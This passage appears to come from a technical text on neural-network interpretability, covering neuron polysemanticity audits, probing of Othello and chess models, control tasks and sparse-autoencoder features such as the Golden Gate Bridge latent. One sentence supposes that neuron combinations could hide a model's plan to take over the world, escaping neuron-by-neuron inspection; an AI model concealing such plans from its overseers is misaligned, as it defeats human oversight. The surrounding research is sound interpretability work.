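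He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related meanings one after another during training. One language-model neuron began as a detector for the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Superposition, by contrast, puts features together because they rarely occur together, regardless of what they mean. If recursive generalization is the cause, each new meaning should be related to an earlier one, and researchers who save copies of the network during training should be able to see the meanings appear in order.

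### Why the percentages are not comparable

The figures that spread most widely were about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Press coverage compared the 90% figure with one of 1.7% from 2023, when Cammarata worked on an OpenAI project to interpret the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He has since returned to GPT-2 XL, and Hindustan Times reports a figure of about 70% for that model.

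| Share | Network | Units counted | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A written explanation accounts for over half the variance of the neuron's activation |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Random sample of 500 neurons | Just one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The 2023 standard was much stricter. A language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, then tried to predict the neuron's activation word by word from the explanation alone. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the 1.7% was 5,203 neurons, whose explanations accounted for more than half of the variance. A neuron that fires only for ships, but at strengths that are hard to predict, would fail this test even though it has one main meaning.

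The two GPT-2 XL figures describe the same network, whose weights have not changed since 2019, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a looser standard. The figures alone can't show how much each contributed. Sampling error is small by comparison, at about four percentage points either way for a sample of 500.

The Qwen figure also counts poles rather than whole neurons. In Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation is the product of two quantities, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is a pole. Suppose a neuron is strongly positive for Tuesdays and strongly negative for trumpets. The audit would count two clean poles, although most people would call the neuron polysemantic. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, 81% of neurons have two clean poles, but each of those neurons might still respond to two unrelated things.

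Cammarata acknowledges much of this in a long note to the 90% figure, where he explains that it depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron activates most strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages and the steam engines of the period. When he looked more closely at strong activations in small sets of neurons, about 97% of the neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures. He says he included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. Mowshowitz, who is broadly positive about the essay, also says that the jump from 1.7% to 90% was not like-for-like.

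Some of the difference may come from the networks themselves. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata argues that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize.

### How strict a single meaning should be

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

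One can describe the "iy" neuron as a single concept with a history, or as a detector for a few letters and also for a phrase. Someone who knew only about the letters would never predict the phrase. A more demanding audit would include a control, such as mixing the strongest examples of two unrelated neurons and asking the same judge whether the mixture has one main job. If the judge often said yes, the 90% figure would mean much less.

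Other examples are more convincing. Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought the mixture was arbitrary until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both. Anyone can check the decoding, so the common pattern depends little on a generous interpretation.

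Cammarata answers the general complaint by arguing that little in interpretability depends on where one draws the line around "one thing". He cares about why things share a neuron, and would treat a neuron's two or three meanings as a group that the network represents as similar. This is a reasonable answer for someone studying how training organizes a network, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to detect one of the meanings without the others.

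In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at how a neuron affects the model's output. Each neuron in the language models they studied adds one fixed direction, scaled by the neuron's value, to the activation that later layers read. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, and an automated description based on the neuron's inputs does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view of what neurons do, though a neuron with a single effect can still be a poor detector for any one of the things that trigger it.

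### The technical paper

Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it does not make the underlying problems easier, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The technical companion that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. The paper, which Cammarata co-wrote, replaced most of the judgement calls with measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many separate groups of neurons.

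Tigges and colleagues first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the groups they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest responses, which are also the easiest to describe. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted its uses into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

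They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. From a description alone, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In the range where a neuron fires strongly, replacing its real activations with the judge's guesses undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. New texts written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

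This answers much of the complaint about rigour, and predicting activations is a much better test than finding a plausible label. But the 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. The French probe in the invented layer would also do well against random English, even though it fired on an English restaurant review. The problem is worse when a neuron rarely fires. If it fires in one passage in a hundred, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, the neuron will have fired in only about one in six of the passages the judge picks.

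The finding about weak activations came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. When the same 2.9% rise in loss was allowed, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. Larger models therefore use a smaller share, but they have so many more neurons that the number in use per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In Goodfire's own test model, the share under Goodfire's rule is about 18% once the count includes a group of always-on neurons that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim directly.

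### From neurons to circuits

Even a perfect description of every neuron wouldn't explain how the neurons work together. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings, *Media Monitor* reports. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because describing what a neuron responds to is a small part of explaining a computation. Many responses to the essay argue that circuits matter more than single neurons. HeadTopics attributes this argument to Nanda, while other coverage attributes it to Hilton.

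According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that studying neurons individually gives an incomplete picture. A neuron for pointed objects looks harmless, but in combination with a neuron for socks it could be part of a plan to take over the world, and studying either neuron alone would not reveal this. If 286,000 neurons contribute to a single token, as in the Gemma 3 counts, there are far too many possible combinations for researchers to check one by one.

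Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it goes on because, as in a crossword, each solved neuron limits what its neighbours can mean. He thinks AI agents can do most of the labour. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs. Shone and Dunlap offer some support. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact was still readable despite being spread out.

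In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how well neurons detect a single feature, harmful text. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally did better than keyword search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they needed no labels or extra training. They also steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

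## The board position inside a game-playing network

Board games, like the toy model, let researchers check what they read from the activations against the truth. A network trained only on records of moves never receives a picture of the board, but the rules determine the position after every move. For this reason, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) proposed chess as a test of language models. Chess is a harder test than the toy model because the network has to work out the feature values from the moves instead of receiving them as input.

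Most of the work uses Othello, which is simpler than chess. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game record lists only the squares played, so a disc can change colour several times without those changes appearing in the record.

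### Black and white, mine and theirs

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers, with activations of 512 numbers. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained only on games that start with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02%.

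Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least a fifth of the squares. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of ReLU units reduced the error to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way".

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, used the same labels and found that a linear probe worked even on a single-layer network.

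| Labels | Probe | Lowest error, trained network | Lowest error, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.4% | 63% |

The 63% error is odd, since always answering "empty" would give an error of only about 53%. The comparison between the trained networks doesn't depend on the 63% figure.

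The relabelling works because colour is a product of two things the network represents separately. For one square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move, −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and 0 if the square is empty. Let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour c, which is 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t

| To move | Disc belongs to | m | t | Colour c |
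|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Player to move | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

Suppose the activation contains both m and t along directions of their own, and that the four cases are equally common. A linear probe reads m perfectly. But c has no correlation with either m or t, so the best linear prediction of c is its average, with an R² of 0. If we plot the four cases with m on one axis and t on the other, the two black cases sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the white ones. This is the same kind of failure as in the toy example with h = f₁ + 2f₂. A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units:

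c = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

This gives the right colour in all four cases, and 0 for an empty square.

The account also predicts roughly how accurate the linear probe should be. A linear probe can read whether a square is empty, because that doesn't depend on whose turn it is. On average over a game, about 47% of squares are empty. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of the others with even odds would be right on about 73% of squares. Nanda and colleagues measured 75% for black and white.

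The network's tracking of the game contributes little even to this 75%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline in which every disc keeps the colour it had when it was placed. The reported figures imply that this baseline matches the real board on about 80% of squares. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, below the baseline. The linear probe for mine and theirs scored 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

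Representing discs as the current player's or the opponent's makes sense in hindsight, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. A network that has to predict moves for both sides can use one computation instead of two. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the components that carry information from earlier moves to later ones) that attended only to every other move, so each collected the moves of one player.

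Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. So a claim that a feature is linear, or that it is missing, always depends partly on the labels the researcher chose. This applies to board games too, because a researcher can know the true position without knowing which description of it the network uses.

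### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the position that the probes read, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one chosen disc as a different colour. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions had 0.12 errors on average with the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. They repeated the test on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, where the network couldn't have memorized any moves, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

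Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with a single addition. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square, which left 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02. They had to make the change at several layers, possibly because the unedited information was still available to later layers. Li and colleagues show an example in which the layer after an edit restored the original colour.

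These edits also pass part of the test for isolating a feature. The set of legal moves depends on many squares at once, so an edit that scrambled the neighbouring squares would usually add errors. But damage to a square that affects no legal move would go unnoticed.

The network relies on more than its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest at which the network's predicted moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the moves often became legal at an earlier layer than the board became readable. Editing the board representation still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, against 1.99 without the edit, so the network was using the representation there as well. It may also have a shortcut for crowded boards, where an empty square is more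 likely to be a legal move.

### From Othello to chess

Random Othello games are unusual training data, and the linear methods had worked poorly on a version of Othello-GPT trained on games between people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset, with about 130,000 games, was too small. He trained chess networks on 16 million human games, written out character by character. A linear probe then assigned 99.6% of squares to the correct one of 13 classes (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour), compared with about 75% on untrained networks. He trained separate sets of probes for white's moves and black's moves. Within each set it is always the same player's turn, so labelling pieces "white" and "black" is equivalent to labelling them "mine" and "yours", with the labels swapped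 for black's moves.

His edits were less clean than those in Othello. He picked a piece the network was about to move and subtracted its direction to delete it from the internal board. The edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on the board with the piece missing from 40.5% to 92.0%. Before the edit, most of the illegal moves came from the network still moving that piece. But in the example he shows, deleting one pawn also made the probe's reading of the other pawns less distinct, so the direction for one pawn did not fully isolate it.

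All of these probes learned from labels. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used the same kinds of networks to ask how much of the board a sparse autoencoder finds without them. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. Both use F1, which combines precision P and sensitivity S:

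F1 = 2PS / (P + S)

Coverage is the F1 score of the single latent that best detects a fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", averaged over all the facts. Board reconstruction uses every latent that is at least 95% precise for some fact. It counts a fact as true in a position whenever any of that fact's precise latents fires, then scores the reconstructed position.

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
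|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAE | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a randomly initialized network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The SAEs do much better on reconstruction because many latents detect combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions, and one latent fires only on the 40 that also have the pawn. Its precision is perfect and its sensitivity is 0.4, so its F1 is 0.57. Two more latents of the same kind might fire on another 30 and another 20 of the positions. Coverage is based on only the best of the three latents, but together they identify the knight in 90 of the 100 positions, for an F1 of 0.95.

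The SAE scores are favourable in some ways. They are the best of many SAEs, and a second table in the paper gives 0.41 and 0.67 for chess. The researchers also needed the true positions to identify which latents were precise for which facts. Someone who did not already know what a chessboard was would have found it much harder to reconstruct the board from the latents. The researchers also took activations only from the point just before white's move, which avoids the question of whether the network represents pieces by colour or as mine and theirs.

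### Facts that the move number reveals

Early in a chess game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a probe can get much of the board right just from how far the game has progressed. Karvonen and colleagues therefore excluded pieces on their starting squares from the scores. An SAE trained on the chess network's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.01 on reconstruction with those pieces excluded and 0.52 with them included. The score of the linear probe on the sixth layer fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 when the researchers masked the starting squares and the empty ones.

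The same problem affects some of the more strategic facts tested. The table gives F1 scores for a linear probe and for the best single latent, on the trained network and on a randomly initialized copy.

| Fact about the player to move | Probe, trained | Probe, random | Latent, trained | Latent, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Still has the right to castle | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
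| Still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Could give check with the next move | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Has a pinned piece | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The trained network gets a perfect score for castling, but a random network that has learned nothing scores 0.89. Players lose the right to castle as the game goes on, and the game record has a special notation for castling, so the move number and a few characters are enough for a good guess. Comparison with the random network is less informative for check. Chess records mark a check with a plus sign, so the trained network could score 1.00 by copying a recent character, without identifying which piece attacks the king.

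A middling F1 can reflect how common a fact is rather than how well a latent detects it. The latent for "could give check" scores 0.54, but a latent in the random network does almost as well. A detector that always fires would score 0.52 on any fact that is true in 35% of positions.

### Whether the score belongs to the probe

A more capable probe can score well partly by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tried to measure this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For comparison, they also trained probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags were unrelated to grammar, so a probe could predict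 them only by memorizing which tag went with which word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, which is different from the selectivity of an edit.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

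The three probes look the same in the first column alone. The large nonlinear probe could have reached its score mostly by memorizing words, while the linear probe had less capacity to do so. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) but higher selectivity (31.4) than on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may do better only because the word itself is easier to recognize there.

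Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, called the choice between a rich representation and a clever probe a "false dichotomy". If the question is how much information an activation R contains about a property T, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and H(T | R) is what remains once the activation is known. A probe's prediction error can only overstate the remaining uncertainty. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest one. Handicapping the probe makes the estimate worse.

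This is correct, but it makes the question less interesting. Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out that a network's activations contain at most as much information about a sentence as the sentence itself, and under mild assumptions exactly as much, so a good enough probe would find everything in every layer. They conclude that the field needs a better definition of how easy a property is to extract, which is close to what Hewitt and Liang were trying to measure. In Shi and colleagues' terms, Pimentel and colleagues ask whether a feature is present, while most people who train probes want to know whether it is accessible. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between representation and probe, and found that Hewitt and Liang's method of choosing a probe largely agrees in practice with that of Pimentel and colleagues.

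Control tasks assume that a good score on random tags can only come from the probe, but the random tags depend only on the word's identity, which the activations contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe scored 74.48% on the control task, even though other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself.

In Othello, the moves determine the position, and a short program can compute it. A powerful enough probe could therefore work out the board from the move list, even if the network had not. The nonlinear probe's 1.7% error would prove little on its own, but the same probe has an error of about 25% on an untrained network. This control isn't perfect, since an untrained network may also preserve less of the move list. Nonlinear scores also depend on how the probe was built. *How High Is 0.6?* reports 89.2% for its own nonlinear probe on black and white, using the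 network that Li and colleagues released, while their probe was right on over 98% of squares. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" is better evidence, because it cannot multiply its inputs together or simulate a game, and the edits show that the network uses the directions the probe found.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a language model's written reasoning will work when it is patched in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only where in the reasoning an activation came from, much as a chess probe can use the move number. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same point in the reasoning. All 50 main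 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

### Structure and rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello result in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* by training seven kinds of language model on the game, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' representations to squares on the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using any labelled pairs. Representations of the board are therefore not limited to one small network.

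How well a network represents the board may depend on its training objective. In ordinary training, a network can learn to compute something at one move because it helps predict moves several turns later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares this with "myopic" training, which removes that incentive, and finds that the myopic network represents the board much less well. But the myopic network was also worse at predicting moves and its training was less stable, so it could represent the board less well just because it is a worse network overall.

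Researchers have also asked whether the individual squares are the right features. An ordinary linear probe learns 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead built each direction from one part for the square and another for its state. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained both kinds of probe on the same activations. The two-part probe had 57.6% as many parameters and was right on 99.20% of squares, compared with 99.37% for the ordinary probe. "Mine on D3" can therefore be one feature or a combination of two, and probe accuracy hardly distinguishes between these possibilities.

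Cao and colleagues were mainly interested in the rules. They point to a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, in which a network trained on championship games accepted a move after one sequence and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a few of the network's moves with other legal ones, it usually went on to produce an invalid game. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Cao and colleagues take this as a warning that a network can have a readable board without having a coherent model of the game. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe misread at least 9.4% of squares in their championship network.

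When Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by sampling its own moves, 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move. This is consistent with the tiny error rate that Li and colleagues reported, because sampling sometimes picks an unlikely move, and a chance of about 0.2% per move adds up over 58 moves. Cao and colleagues then replaced single moves in real games with illegal ones and trained linear probes on the activations. The probes distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the task also included identifying the broken rule, the probes were least accurate for discs placed on occupied squares, although occupancy is among the easiest features to read from this network.

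They also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, by measuring the distance between activations at successive moves and looking for a change in that distance. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one 68% of the time. The best of eight SAEs raised this to about 75%. Without an SAE, the detector caught 66% of the illegal moves at the cutoff they chose, but also flagged about a third of the legal ones. They have not yet tested whether pushing the activations along one of the rule directions makes the network break that rule.

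## Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge: features found without labels

The Othello probes were trained on labels giving the true state of every square. For most features of a language model, nobody has such labels, or even a list of features to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labels. Researchers at Anthropic have described two SAE latents in detail, one for Arabic script in a very small language model and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in a commercial model. Both latents detect roughly what their names suggest, but it is less clear whether they are units of the network or products of the method.

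### From activation to latents and back

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a value z for each of n latents, and the decoder uses those values to rebuild the activation:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_n d_n

Here eᵢ is the encoder direction of latent i, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and cᵢ shifts its reading up or down. The constant b is subtracted at the start and added back at the end. Researchers call the set of decoder directions a dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the loss small:

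L = average of |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many latents are active at once. Decoder directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions.

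The penalty also shrinks the values. If the right value for a latent is 2 and no other latent is active, the loss for a value of z is (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2. Many newer SAEs therefore replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to 0. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent.

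In the invented three-neuron layer, the English poem has activation (0, 1.2, 1.6). Suppose an SAE uses the layer's four feature directions as both its encoder and decoder directions, with b and every c set to 0.

| Latent | Direction | Reading | After the ReLU | With a top-1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In French | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| About food | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.72 | 0 | 0 |
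| Is a question | (0, 0, 1) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Is in verse | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the ReLU alone, two wrong latents fire and the reconstructed activation is (0.58, 1.97, 3.2). Only the verse latent fires under the top-1 rule, and the reconstruction is exact.

If the poem is in French, with a French value of 2, the activation becomes (1.2, 2.8, 1.6). A top-2 rule picks the right two latents but gives each a value of 2.96 instead of 2, because the encoder reads them separately and each reading includes cross-talk from the other feature. Training can reduce this error by choosing encoder directions that differ from the decoder directions, and sparse optimization would avoid it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose the weaker method, an SAE, because they worried that a strong solver might recover features the network itself cannot access.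 An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers.

### A latent for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on 8 billion of its activations. One latent seemed to respond to Arabic script. This was easy to check because Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of all scripts, so the researchers could score every token by how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in text generally.

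Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share was 25% for the weakest activations and 98% for those above 5. The weak false alarms matter less to the model's output, because in this network a latent's effect grows with its value. Someone using the latent as a detector would set a threshold to exclude weak activations.

The latent's sensitivity was lower. In the examples the researchers looked at, it missed the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different latent fired in exactly those places. When the model split a character into two tokens, the latent fired only on the second, and another latent fired on the first. Across 40 million tokens, the latent's activation correlated at 0.74 with the Unicode test. For two yes-or-no signals that are rarely on, the correlation is close to the square root of precision times sensitivity,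 so 0.74 would correspond to a sensitivity of about 68%. This estimate is rough because the actual calculation used the strength of the activation. The SAE detects Arabic script well, but it uses several latents.

No single neuron responds to Arabic script the way the latent does. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples of every neuron and found one Arabic text in total. The latent's direction combines at least 27 neurons, and the neuron with the most similar activation responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

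The latent also affects the output in the expected way. This is independent evidence, because the SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the network later does with them. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts. When the researchers held the latent at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers from 1 to 10, the text it produced also matched the label.

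They ran most of the same tests on three other latents and looked for counterparts in a second network trained on the same data from a different random initialization.

| Latent | Correlation with a simple rule for the context | Correlation with the closest latent from the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
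| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Some of the figures are low because the rule is inaccurate. The rule for Base64 also accepts hexadecimal numbers, which have a separate latent. The rule for DNA rejects sequences with spaces, and in nearly all the disagreements the researchers inspected, the latent was right.

Bricken and colleagues picked these four because they are easy to check, so they are not typical. Across the whole SAE, the median correlation with the closest latent from the second network was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. A rater who did not know which were which gave latents a median interpretability score of 12 out of 14 and neurons a median of 0. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions preserved 79% of what the layer contributed to the model's predictions.

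### The Golden Gate Bridge

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three SAEs on its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

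One of these latents responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. No simple rule can determine whether a text is about the bridge, so the researchers asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Essentially all of the strongest activations occurred on references to the bridge. Weaker ones also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength might reflect the model's confidence or how closely a topic is related to the bridge, or that it might include interference from other features. The label could also be slightly wrong.

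They found sensitivity harder to measure. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and in each one this latent had the highest average activation of any latent. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. These generalizations are impressive, but an encyclopedia's definition of the bridge is about the easiest possible example.

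The latent became famous for its effect on the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues fixed the latent's value at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model usually answers that it has none, but according to Anthropic, the altered model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and mentioned the bridge in answer to almost any question. Anthropic put this version online for 24 hours and described some of its answers in the announcement *Golden Gate Claude*. When a user asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

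The announcement calls the intervention a "precise, surgical change" to the activations. That fairly describes the edit, but its effects spread to unrelated topics such as budgeting and love stories. On the test from the city experiments, the edit would score well on Cause, because it reliably brings up the bridge, and badly on Iso, because it changes other answers too. But the edit sets the latent to ten times its normal maximum, far outside its usual range, so the demonstration is little evidence of how selective a moderate edit would be.

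Some other edits in the same work had effects closer to the latents' labels. One latent fires on functions that add numbers. When the researchers fixed it at five times its maximum and asked the model for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. Another latent fires on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on typos in English. When the researchers set it to a strongly negative value and showed the model a program with a misspelled variable, the model gave the output of the corrected program. These examples come from a few prompts, however, and Templeton and colleagues did not count how many unrelated answers changed.

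### Larger dictionaries, narrower latents

The smallest of the three SAEs had one latent for San Francisco. The middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same pattern, which they call feature splitting, in the one-layer model. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for Base64, their SAE with 4,096 had three, and their SAE with 16,384 had many more.

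Of the three Base64 latents, one fired mainly on letters and another on digits. This distinction is useful to the model because the tokenizer merges two adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The researchers had not been looking for a feature like the third, which looked arbitrary until they decoded its examples and found readable text.

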